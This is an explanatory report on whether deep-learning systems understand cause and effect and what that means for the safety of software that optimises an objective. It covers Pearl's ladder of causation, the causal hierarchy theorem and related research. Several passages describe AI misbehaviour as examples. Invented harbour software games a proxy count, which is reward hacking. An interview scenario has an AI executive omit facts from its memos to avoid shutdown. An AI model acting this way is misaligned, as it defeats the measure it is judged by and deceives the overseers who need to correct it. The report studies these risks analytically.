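# Whether AI systems understand cause and effect, and what this means for the safety of software that optimises an objective

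## The claim, and what understanding cause and effect would mean

Causal reasoning is the ability to work out what causes what, and to predict from this what an action will do. People rely on it when they take a medicine, set a price or look for the fault in an engine. Computer scientists have long disputed whether machines that learn from data can do the same. The dispute grew sharper in the 2010s with the success of deep learning, a method that adjusts the internal settings of a large network of simple numerical units until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nearly all prominent AI systems today use deep learning, including language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of these systems now work as agents, which choose an action, observe the result and choose again.

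Critics say that deep learning finds patterns but does not understand cause and effect. They often add that this makes it unsafe. Engineers build or train such systems to maximise or minimise a number, called the objective function, and critics argue that a system with no knowledge of causes will do harm in pursuing it. The charge is often put as "algorithms on steroids", a phrase with no particular author. The phrase does little to settle whether the critics are right, since every computer program is an algorithm. We need to examine whether deep learning lacks an understanding of causes, and whether that would make it dangerous.

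### Who makes the charge

The most developed version comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) sorted questions into three levels, now better known as the ladder of causation. Questions of association concern how far one observation should change our belief about another, such as how much a symptom raises the chance of a disease. Questions of intervention concern what will happen if someone acts, such as whether aspirin will cure this headache or what will happen if the government bans cigarettes. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin.

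Pearl argued that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, a shop cannot tell from its sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price. Customers will react to the new price, and past price rises may have happened under different conditions that also affected what people bought.

On this account, learning machines work almost entirely with observations and so stay at the bottom of the ladder. Pearl anticipated the objection that deep learning pursues subtler goals than older statistics. He answered that a system which optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, remains at the level of association however sophisticated that property is. In a May 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that the achievements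 of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting", which means drawing the line that passes closest to the dots on a graph. He said he was still very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. He thought the next step was a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer open questions. He expected people to write models of reality for machines at first, and machines to propose and test their own models later.

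Pearl's argument concerns learning from passive observation. In the same paper, he allowed that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning software learns them by carrying out its own actions. The strict argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that acts and sees the results. The argument also assumes that the data are bare records of events, but today's language models learn from text that is full of people's statements about causes. Pearl has since remarked on this difference.

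Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie put the charge more loosely in *AI Can't Reason Why*, a *Wall Street Journal* essay of May 2018. They argued that machine-learning programs cannot tell whether the rooster's crowing makes the sun rise or the other way round. Marcus also used an everyday example in *Deep learning nails correlation. Causation is another matter*. He repeated a statisticians' joke that people with bigger hands know more words on average, which is true because adults have bigger hands than children and have had longer to read. The economist Susan Athey argued in an article from Stanford's business school that more data and more complex algorithms will leave some problems unsolved, and that public policy needs machine learning combined with methods for inferring causes.

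The phrase "curve fitting on steroids" appears in Mind Matters' *AI* (2020), a criticism of AI Feynman, a program that had recovered 100 equations from a well-known physics textbook. The program's developers had generated the data from each equation and specified which variables it contained, so the program only had to find the form of the relationship. These details are more useful than the slogan because they show what the program did not have to do, such as pick out the relevant variables or decide what data to collect.

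Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn, starts from that last gap. Her central idea, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (December 2025), is that babies learn like scientists, by running experiments and revising their beliefs. In CIFAR's *Racing for Cause* (2024), she argued that language models belong with writing, print and internet search as technologies for passing on information. Her objection would hold even if a model answered every causal question correctly, because someone else would have discovered the answers.

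In November 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived Pearl's line that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" and applied it to language models in *QOTD*, a quote-of-the-day column on the technology site TechRadar. The blog essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* objects that treating deep learning purely as statistics misses crucial aspects of its success, because the field uses statistical words for a radically different process. That may well be right about the process, but Pearl's claim is about what the data contain, so it would apply to any method of getting information out of them.

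### A barometer and a storm

In the Quanta interview, Pearl uses the example of a barometer. The needle falls when a storm is coming, but an algebraic equation linking the two is symmetric, so it cannot express that the weather moves the needle but not the reverse. Adding air pressure makes the example more useful, because a drop in pressure both moves the needle and makes storms more likely.

In an invented example, a harbour office keeps records for 1,000 days. Pressure is low on 200 of them and normal on 800. Storms come on 140 of the low-pressure days and 40 of the normal ones. The office's barometer reads low on 190 of the low-pressure days and, wrongly, on 40 of the normal ones. Its errors are unrelated to the weather.

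Two things are associated when they vary together in the data, whatever the reason. The barometer reads low on 230 days, and storms come on 135 of those (59%), compared with 18% of all 1,000 days. A forecaster can use that difference to predict storms without knowing any physics.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, and Pearl writes it as do(X = x). Suppose a clerk pushes the needle to "low" every morning. Storms will still come on 18% of days, because pushing the needle does not affect the weather. The figure from the records was 59%. The two figures differ because of a confounder, a common cause (here the air pressure) that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other.

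A causal model is a description of which variables affect which, and how strongly, from which one can compute the results of interventions. The harbour's model has an arrow from pressure to needle, an arrow from pressure to storm, and none between needle and storm. With the model in hand, Pearl's formula gives the effect of the clerk's action from the records alone:

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = Σ P(storm | reading = low, pressure = z) × P(pressure = z), summed over the possible pressures z.

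Here that comes to 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.18. The ordinary forecast uses the same two storm rates but weights them by how common each pressure is on days when the needle reads low, which gives 0.59. The choice of weights came from the model, not the records, and Pearl pointed out that the data can do little to check it. For example, every possible table of records is consistent with the diagram in which one variable affects two others and one of those two may also affect the other. Confidence in the answer therefore has to rest on the assumptions behind the arrows.

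A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose the needle read low yesterday and a storm came. The storm would certainly still have come if the clerk had held the needle at "fair", because the needle has no influence on storms. The 18% is an average over all days, so it is the wrong answer for a day when we know a storm came. Pearl noted that experiments alone do not answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can rerun a trial on patients who received a drug to see how the same people would have fared without it.

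Suppose the harbour office installs software that can adjust the instrument, and gives it an objective function. The software could end up pinning the needle at "fair" for either of two reasons. In the first case, the objective is to minimise actual storms, and the software has learned only that high readings go with calm weather. It pins the needle to prevent storms because it has mistaken a correlate for a cause. In the second case, the objective is to minimise low readings, which are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the office wants. This software has an accurate causal model, in which moving the needle changes the score but not the weather, and it pins the needle to improve the score. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not achieve what the score was meant to measure. An observer would see the same stuck needle in both cases,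 but better causal knowledge would correct only the first.

The forecasting software would also fail if the office moved it to a station in the mountains, where air pressure is lower all year. Low readings there no longer signal storms, so software that learned the old association would forecast a storm every morning. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it works in. Pearl argued that coping with such changes requires a causal model of the environment, because associations don't show which mechanism has changed. A forecaster whose model included altitude's effect on pressure would subtract that effect from the readings and continue to work.

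### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a network with random settings. Its developers feed it text in small pieces, called tokens, each about the length of a short word. At every point the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The objective function is a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and the training procedure adjusts every setting slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The model is then trained by reward. It writes answers or attempts tasks, and each attempt receives a score, which may come from people's ratings, from a second network that imitates those ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The training procedure makes the choices that led to high scores more probable.

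Pearl's 2018 description fits the text stage fairly well. The network's predictions don't affect the text, so it only observes, although the text includes a great many reports of experiments and explanations of why things happen. The description fits training by reward much less well, because the model's own outputs determine what follows. Training by reward also introduces the proxy problem, since raters can like a false answer and code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

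### Five abilities under one word

Psychologists who study causal understanding in people divide it into several abilities. Goddu and Gopnik (2024), in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, observe that children, like many animals, learn to control their movements and act effectively. Like a smaller number of species, children also intervene, changing their surroundings in targeted ways. Only humans also build abstract theories and imagine alternative pasts. For AI systems, a division into five abilities is more practical because researchers can test each one separately.

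| Ability | What it would be with the barometer | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting known causal facts | Stating that barometers do not cause storms | Question-and-answer tests on familiar subjects |
| Reasoning correctly from a stated causal model | Computing the 18% from the arrows and the figures | Question-and-answer tests with invented variables; studies of network internals |
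| Finding causes in unfamiliar data | Working out, from columns without names, that one quantity drives the other two | Mathematical results on what records can reveal; tests on newly made data |
| Choosing informative experiments | Deciding to move the needle and watch the sky | Tests in which AI agents run experiments |
| Using causal knowledge when acting | Leaving the needle alone when the job is to keep ships safe | Mathematical results on what good performance implies; experiments on trained optimisers; the record of systems in use |

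Recitation is the easiest of these to show and the least informative. A model's training text probably includes the sentence "barometers do not cause storms", or something close to it, many times. Test designers therefore invent variables that no text mentions, to make the system reason from the stated causal model. Even then, regularities in how the questions are worded may lead it to the right answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that science lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow from those that psychologists use with babies and animals. She gives the example of a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the person asking. Her subject is reasoning in general, but the same concern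 applies to causal tests and is one reason to look inside networks as well as at their answers.

In practice, a system can be good at inferring a causal rule but less good at choosing tests to find it. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports an experiment with a "blicket detector", a device that responds when the right objects are present. Adults and a range of language models chose their own tests to work out which objects mattered. Some of the leading models came close to human accuracy in inferring the rule, but the models often explored less efficiently. A test that supplied the evidence would have missed this weakness. Adults also needed more tests when the effect required several causes at once than when any one of them was enough, which is a reason not to make perfect performance the standard.

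The ability to act on causal relationships matters most for safety, and good answers to questions about them are weak evidence of that ability. A model might explain confounding correctly when asked, then rely on a confounded signal an hour later during a long task. A system may also act well across many situations without being able to state any of the relationships it uses. This report therefore treats the mathematical question of what good performance implies separately from tests that put questions in words.

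### Two claims about safety

The safety half of the charge also combines two claims. The first is that a system without causal knowledge is dangerous because it will act on correlates and fail when conditions change, without any visible sign of error, and that the harm grows with the authority people give it. The standard example is a medical model that learned to treat asthma as a good sign in pneumonia patients. The second is that such a system is too limited to be dangerous. In the more alarming scenarios, a machine plans many steps ahead and gets round the people trying to stop it, and it could not plan without being able to predict the effects of its own actions.

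Critics can hold both claims if they have different harms in mind. A system too limited to outwit anyone might still send home patients who should be in intensive care. But the claims have opposite implications for progress, because teaching machines about causes makes them safer if their ignorance is the danger, but removes a protection if their ignorance keeps them harmless. Neither claim accounts for the harbour software, which fully understood the barometer and gamed the count.

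Interviews with 97 AI researchers give some evidence of how they think about that last case. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, conducted them in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post releasing the first eleven conversations, describes them as semi-structured video calls of 40 to 60 minutes with researchers who had answered a cold email and were paid. The invitations did not mention AI safety, but very few people replied, which Gates said biased the sample towards friendly people. Gates also set out reasons for concern during the interviews, so the researchers were responding to an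 argument from someone who took it seriously.

Gates asked the interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Gates then asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. By the project's count, 55 interviewees at some point called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid. Only 95 gave an answer, so at least 18 must have said both.

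The website lists five common grounds for disagreement. Some interviewees expected the ordinary course of AI development to solve the problem, though the analysts warn that this category was very mixed. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, that testing would catch failures before release, that designers would not write such an objective function, or that perfect alignment was unnecessary. None of the five depends on whether machines understand causes. Some answers about the future of the field were closer to the "too limited" claim. In these, 22% of interviewees thought humanity would never build advanced general AI, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. The interviews took place in early 2022, when Gates's example of an impressive language model was GPT-3.

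*Interview with cvgig*, an anonymous transcript, contains both lines of thought. The interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, thought general AI was at least 50 years away and said that existing tools fail in obvious places when people push them beyond their usual tasks. The interviewee also agreed completely with Gates's argument. Somebody has to state the objective clearly, however good the optimiser is, and the interviewee doubted that a society or even a company could agree on an objective. In the interviewee's view, very simple objectives have pathological consequences in large, complex systems.

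The neuroscientist gave the example of image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can radically alter a network's output. Gates replied that this was a little different from the argument at issue, which concerns a system that plans well enough to work against the people in charge of it. Earlier in the interview, Gates had described an AI executive that needs human approval for its plans and has to summarise each one in a one-page memo. The humans shut the system off when certain facts appear in the memo, so it leaves those facts out. To do that, it needs a fairly good causal model of how a memo changes its reader's decision, whereas an image classifier can go wrong without such a model.

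## Theory: what records alone can reveal about causes

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formalises Pearl's rule that answering a question at one level of the ladder requires information from that level or a higher one, and proves it as the causal hierarchy theorem. An example with two coins illustrates most of the idea.

### Two models with the same records

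Suppose someone has recorded two quantities, X and Y, many times, and each is always 0 or 1. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies X with probability 0.9, taking the opposite value otherwise. In model B, X has no effect on Y. Instead, X always copies a hidden fair coin Z, and Y copies Z with probability 0.9.

| | Model A: X affects Y | Model B: hidden Z affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with X = 1, Y = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
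| Share with X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share with X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share with X = 0, Y = 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance that Y = 1 when we see X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Passive records of X and Y give only the four shares at the top. A billion more observations would make those shares more precise but would still fit both models. The models' predictions differ only when someone sets X by hand. In model A, Y then matches X with probability 0.9. In model B, setting X this way overrides Z's influence on X but doesn't change Z, so the chance that Y = 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

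The records narrow P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) to a range between 0.45 and 0.95. In half of all cases X would have been 1 anyway, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing, and those cases contribute 0.45 to the probability. The records don't show what Y would have been in the other half if X had been set to 1, so those cases could add anything from 0 to 0.5. More data of the same kind will not shrink this range, but a short experiment can distinguish the two models. If we set X to 1 twenty times and choose model A when Y is 1 at least sixteen times, and model B otherwise, we will be right about 96% of the time if A is true and more than 99% of the time if B is.

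Even someone who had established model A by experiment could not answer every counterfactual question. Suppose X and Y were both 1 in a particular case, and we ask whether Y would still have been 1 if X had been 0. Two versions of the model give different answers, even though every experiment on X gives the same results under both. In the first, Y copies X in 90% of cases and reverses it in the other 10%, so this must have been a case of copying, and Y would have been 0. In the second, Y copies X in 80% of cases, is stuck at 1 in 10% and is stuck at 0 in 10%, so there is a one-in-nine chance that Y was stuck at 1 and would still have been 1.

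### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a causal model as a set of rules, one for each variable we can observe. Each rule determines the variable's value from other variables and hidden background factors, which have their own probabilities. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant. Anyone with the complete model can compute the answers to questions at all three levels of the ladder.

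In practice we have data but not the true model, so it matters how many different models would fit the data. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher. If that happened, we could build any model that fitted our records and read the causal answers off it, even if its rules were wrong. They proved that collapse almost never happens, in the sense that if we draw a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that a level collapses in it is zero. Exceptions do exist. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always copies X, experiments settle all the counterfactuals.

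The exceptions all concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals, and there are none at the step from observation to intervention. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states, observed frequencies never determine the results of every intervention unless we add assumptions. For any true model, the proof builds a second model that fits the same records exactly but gives a different result for some intervention. If the variables are associated, a single hidden cause sets all of them in the second model, much as in model B. If the variables are unrelated in the records, the second model contains an effect that doesn't show up there. Bareinboim and colleagues give the case of a treatment and a recovery that look like two independent coin flips, although giving everyone the treatment would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4, because the only patients it would help are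 among those who don't take it.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for simplified models that group a system's details into broader variables, so describing a system more coarsely does not remove the limit.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the records of another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if nobody did. Doctors had prescribed it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Resistant patients survive on the drug and all others die on it. Software that recommended the drug to everyone because of the first two figures would kill people, and more records of the same kind would only increase its statistical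 confidence in the recommendation.

We can get the right answer from the same records if we also know something about how they arose. Suppose we know that the doctors' choices depended only on blood pressure and chance. The formula from the harbour example then applies, with blood pressure in place of air pressure, and gives the correct figure of 25% for treating everyone.

This is why Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of their field works out which assumptions are enough to answer which questions. Some of these assumptions are quite mild. For example, suppose two quantities are unrelated overall but become related among cases where a third has a particular value. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel out exactly, the third must be an effect of the other two. Methods based on such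 patterns can recover part of a causal diagram from records alone, though they usually leave several diagrams that fit the data equally well. The pattern requires three variables, so it cannot arise when there are only two associated variables, such as X and Y.

The theorem applies to human statisticians as much as to machines, and no amount of computing power overcomes it. But it concerns only what the records determine, and a system can still give the right answer when the records don't settle the question. For example, a system with a built-in preference for simple explanations might choose model A and happen to be right. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) concludes only that training an AI system to predict observations need not make it good at predicting interventions in the worst cases.

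### Text is not a bare record

A language model trained only on tables of X and Y could not choose between A and B. It could if its training text also included one sentence reporting that somebody set X to 1 many times and Y was 1 only half the time. Training text contains many such reports, so much of what the model passively receives comes from the higher levels of the ladder.

Pearl accepted this point in an interview with his co-author, published as Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. He said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for text that contains causal information, and that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore". In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said instead that language models do not violate the ladder, because they work from "assumptions-laden world models" that human authors wrote. The later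 wording is more accurate, because the theorem still holds but doesn't limit a learner whose data already include information from the higher levels.

Pearl remained sceptical about what the models do with this information. When Mackenzie asked for his first reactions to ChatGPT, Pearl described testing it on a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a captain's signal. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second soldier's shot would have been enough to kill him, and Pearl graded the answer A+. He still said that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that a user would have to start from scratch with a problem of the same structure about inoculations. That was a prediction about how a 2023 system would generalise, and it does not follow from the theorem.

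In The Peterman Post, he proposed testing a system by giving it raw data on patients, cancer and smoking, letting it run some experiments, and denying it access to articles on the internet. He thought current language models would fail. His view is close to that of Gopnik, who also objects that the models pass on discoveries rather than make them. He does not think the obstacle is permanent. In *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, in Communications of the ACM, he described a division of labour in which causal methods identify which quantity would answer a question and machine learning estimates it from the data.

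### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, developed the sceptical view in most detail. They called text a "loop hole" in the theorem and illustrated it with chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In their simplified version, which uses coin flips instead of real figures, half of the countries with high chocolate consumption have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. Both figures can be calculated from the records, but the records don't show which one gives the effect of the intervention. A causal diagram does show this, and the diagram can be described in a sentence. Zečević and colleagues call a source of such sentences a "meta" causal model,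 because observing its output is enough to answer questions about interventions in another system.

"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the right answer was in its training text and repeating it reduces the training penalty. Such a model would merely parrot causal facts. In the paper's view, working out from measurements that temperature falls with altitude could count as understanding, but reading it on Wikipedia could not. A model that learned from an encyclopedia would also learn its errors.

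To prove the conjecture, researchers would have to trace the causal facts in the training text to their source and show that repeating them is the best answer under the training objective. Zečević and colleagues thought this infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult". They checked only whether models give the stated facts as answers, and the models of the time did so unevenly.

Some of Zečević and colleagues' own questions pose a difficulty for the conjecture. These questions described chains of causes among made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 answered them all correctly when its prompt included worked examples. Its training text is unlikely to have contained any facts about these things. The researchers objected that worked examples make it impossible to tell understanding from imitation, since a child can also follow the steps of a sum without grasping them. The objection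 is fair, but a model that imitates a form of reasoning and gets new cases right is doing more than reciting facts.

If understanding causes required measuring things rather than reading about them, people would also lack much of that understanding. Few people have measured how temperature changes with altitude, and most of what anyone knows about medicine or history comes from other people's accounts. Pearl similarly told Mackenzie that one can learn a lot of causal information from books. He thought that humans still differ from AI systems because they are born with a causal template, which they go on to revise.

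### Learning to experiment by watching

Another reply is that ChatGPT learns ways of making decisions by imitation, as well as knowledge, and could therefore reason causally without having acted during training. A commenter argued this in *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, an online discussion of Pearl's interview. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with experiments in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

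The simplest task had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in every round. A player first had five moves to set variables and watch the results. It then received an instruction to make one particular variable as large as possible. An expert program set each variable in turn, inferred the links and chose the best action. The learner trained only by predicting the expert's next move in recordings, and never acted during training.

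The researchers also made sure that D never influenced E in the recordings, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. The learner then scored close to the maximum in new rounds where D was the main way to influence E. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever move had produced the highest value or following the correlations. In a follow-up test, learners that could only watch during the new rounds, without setting anything, failed.

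That last result shows why the theorem is no obstacle here. The recordings contained no information about a link from D to E, but the learner learned from them a procedure for finding links, then got the missing information through its own interventions. Similarly, a system that had read about experiments could distinguish between models A and B by setting X and observing Y.

In a harder version with ten variables, the learner received a cue marking the five that mattered, and it learned to experiment on only those, including in combinations that were new to it. Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could discover which feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined whether it carried a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could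 solve rounds where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues directed their conclusion at both Pearl and the parrot argument: "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results of an experiment are still experimental data when someone only reads about them. However, the tasks were small, with predefined variables and few possible experiments, and the researchers had picked the examples in Chinchilla's prompt because they worked well. They expected systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

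Most language models now receive training by reward, which depends on the effects of their own outputs. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning, the general name for this method, as machine learning's example of the intervention level. Pearl told Mackenzie that he would put it at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a chess program can learn which of the moves it has tried works better, but that without a causal model it can infer nothing about a move it has not tried, or about the effect of doing two things together.

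This is true of a program that keeps a separate tally for each action. Neural networks, however, generalise to new actions. A separate theorem, about agents that keep performing well as conditions change, bears on whether they need a causal model to do so. The interventions also cover only what happens during training. A coding model learns how its code affects the tests, which may differ from how the code affects the people who later depend on it.

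### When a model treats its own output as evidence

A system that learned by watching can also make a mistake that a pure observer cannot. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert, without access to what the expert knew, will find that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, which is true of the expert's choices.

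Now the model has to choose a box itself. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice like any other event in the recordings, it will conclude that the prize must be in box 1, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The location of the prize is a confounder in the recordings, since it determined both the expert's choice and the outcome, but it had no influence on the model's choice. Writing θ for the location and a for the box, the two calculations are:

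P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

Both sums run over the two locations. The second is correct for the model's own action and has the same form as the formula for the clerk who pushes the barometer needle.

The mistake does not go away with experience. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator counts its own plays as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best one, relative to any other, by six. A loss should cut those odds to a third, so together the play and the loss double them. In two of three sample runs of twenty rounds, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. When the researchers treated its plays as interventions,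 it explored more widely and ended up favouring the best machine in all three.

For a language model, the hidden factor is whatever the people who wrote its training text knew or intended. A person's statement that cheeseburgers are on the menu is evidence that they are, but the same statement guessed by a model is not. The model nevertheless uses its guess to predict the text that follows. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They add that if a model's output is published on the web and enters later training data, retraining will reinforce its errors.

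The remedy is to treat the model's past outputs as interventions, written do(), and everything from outside as ordinary evidence. Training a model to do this requires a live expert. At each step, the learner predicts what the expert would do and then acts, and the expert reveals what it would have done at that point. The penalty depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, whatever the learner did. In general, recordings cannot replace the live expert. Once the learner departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Adding more recordings does not help, because the expert's actions in all of them were shaped by knowledge the learner lacks.

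Lampinen and colleagues succeeded with recordings alone. In the five-variable task, this was fairly clearly because their expert started out not knowing the causal links and found them by experiment, so the recording contained everything that its later choices depended on. Imitation becomes unreliable when the expert knew more than the recording shows.

How much this affects current language models is an empirical question. Reinforcement learning avoids the error in principle because it treats actions as choices from outside the probability model, and most models now have some training of this kind. Ortega and colleagues also expected the effect to be negligible when the model has enough other information about the hidden factor. For example, an assistant that can see the menu has little reason to rely on its own earlier guess. The danger is greatest when the model has little information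 and cannot get more.

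## Theory: what good performance implies about a system's causal model

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what a learner can conclude from records, but it doesn't address what a system must know to perform well, however it got that knowledge. It is hard to see how software could keep making good decisions while its surroundings change in many ways without some information about what causes what. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this idea: an agent that adapts well enough to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

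### The theorem

The agent in the theorem sees part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score that depends on both the environment and the decision. A policy is the rule that links what the agent sees to what it decides. Regret is the expected score of the best possible policy minus the expected score of the agent's own. An optimal agent has zero regret. If the best possible policy averages 0.80 points and the agent averages 0.76, the agent's regret is 0.04.

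The changes are local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to a variable's value that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it or swapping 0 and 1. The theorem also uses mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Richens and Everitt chose these changes because anyone can describe them without knowing the causal diagram. By contrast, a change such as "make Y depend on X" would be impossible if Y already caused X.

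Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. For almost all environments, the agent's policies then determine an approximate model of everything that influences the score, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit some weak causal links.

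"Almost all" means the same as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment where a variable changes the outcome's spread but not its average, and so never affects which decision is best. The theorem also requires that the best decision depends on the environment, because if one action were always best, an agent could choose it without knowing anything about the environment.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a low-regret decision after any such change, provided it knows what the change was.

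### How a change of guess reveals a probability

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent earns one point for correctly guessing Y, which is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. An outsider knows the scoring rule but not this probability, and can observe only the agent's guesses.

The outsider sets up a series of altered worlds. In each, something forces Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and the outsider tells the agent the value of q. Y is now 1 with probability (1 − q) × 0.8. An optimal agent guesses 1 while this probability is above 0.5 and 0 once it is below, so its guess flips where (1 − q) × 0.8 = 0.5, at q = 0.375. An outsider who sees the flip at 0.375 can recover the 0.8 by solving (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5 for p.

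The outsider then repeats the procedure while holding another variable, X, at a fixed value. The results might look like this:

| What the outsider does to X | Value of q at which the guess flips | Implied chance that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Sets it to 1 | 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Sets it to 0 | 0.167 | 0.6 |

The guess flips at different points in the last two rows, so X affects Y. If it had flipped at the same point in both, X would have had no effect. The same method distinguishes the two coin models that fitted identical records. With X held at 1, an optimal agent in model A keeps guessing 1 until q reaches 0.444. In model B, holding X at 1 leaves Y at 1 only half the time, so even a tiny q makes 0 the better guess. An agent that gets both cases right must have information that the records lacked.

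The outsider's estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.04, its guess could flip anywhere between q = 0.35 and q = 0.40, and the outsider's estimate of the 0.8 could be between 0.77 and 0.83. Doubling the permitted regret widens that range to between 0.74 and 0.87, roughly doubling the error. The outsider would miss an effect of X smaller than this error.

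The full proof repeats this step along chains of causes. It starts with the variables that affect the score directly, then uses their probabilities to find the probabilities of the variables that cause them.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two decisions and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated imperfect agents by letting them choose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the permitted regret. When that limit was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the method still identified the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated the agents' decisions from the true model, so the simulation is evidence that the method works even when agents make some errors, but not evidence that trained networks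 contain causal models.

### What "must have learned" means

The agent in the example could be just a list of the values of q at which to switch, without containing the number 0.8. Anyone with the list and the scoring rule could still calculate the 0.8 and work out that X affects Y. Richens and Everitt call such a policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Their claim is about what one can recover from the agent's behaviour. It leaves open how the agent stores the information and whether it reasons with it, which researchers investigate separately by looking for world models inside trained networks.

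A memorised list of switching points, which arguably would not amount to understanding, is an unlikely explanation of broad success. The list would have to cover every combination of changes, including ones that never occurred in training. With 20 two-valued variables, each left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, before counting mixtures of them. A system of realistic size could hardly memorise them all, so it would need some compact way of generating the answers. This is a practical argument and not part of the proof.

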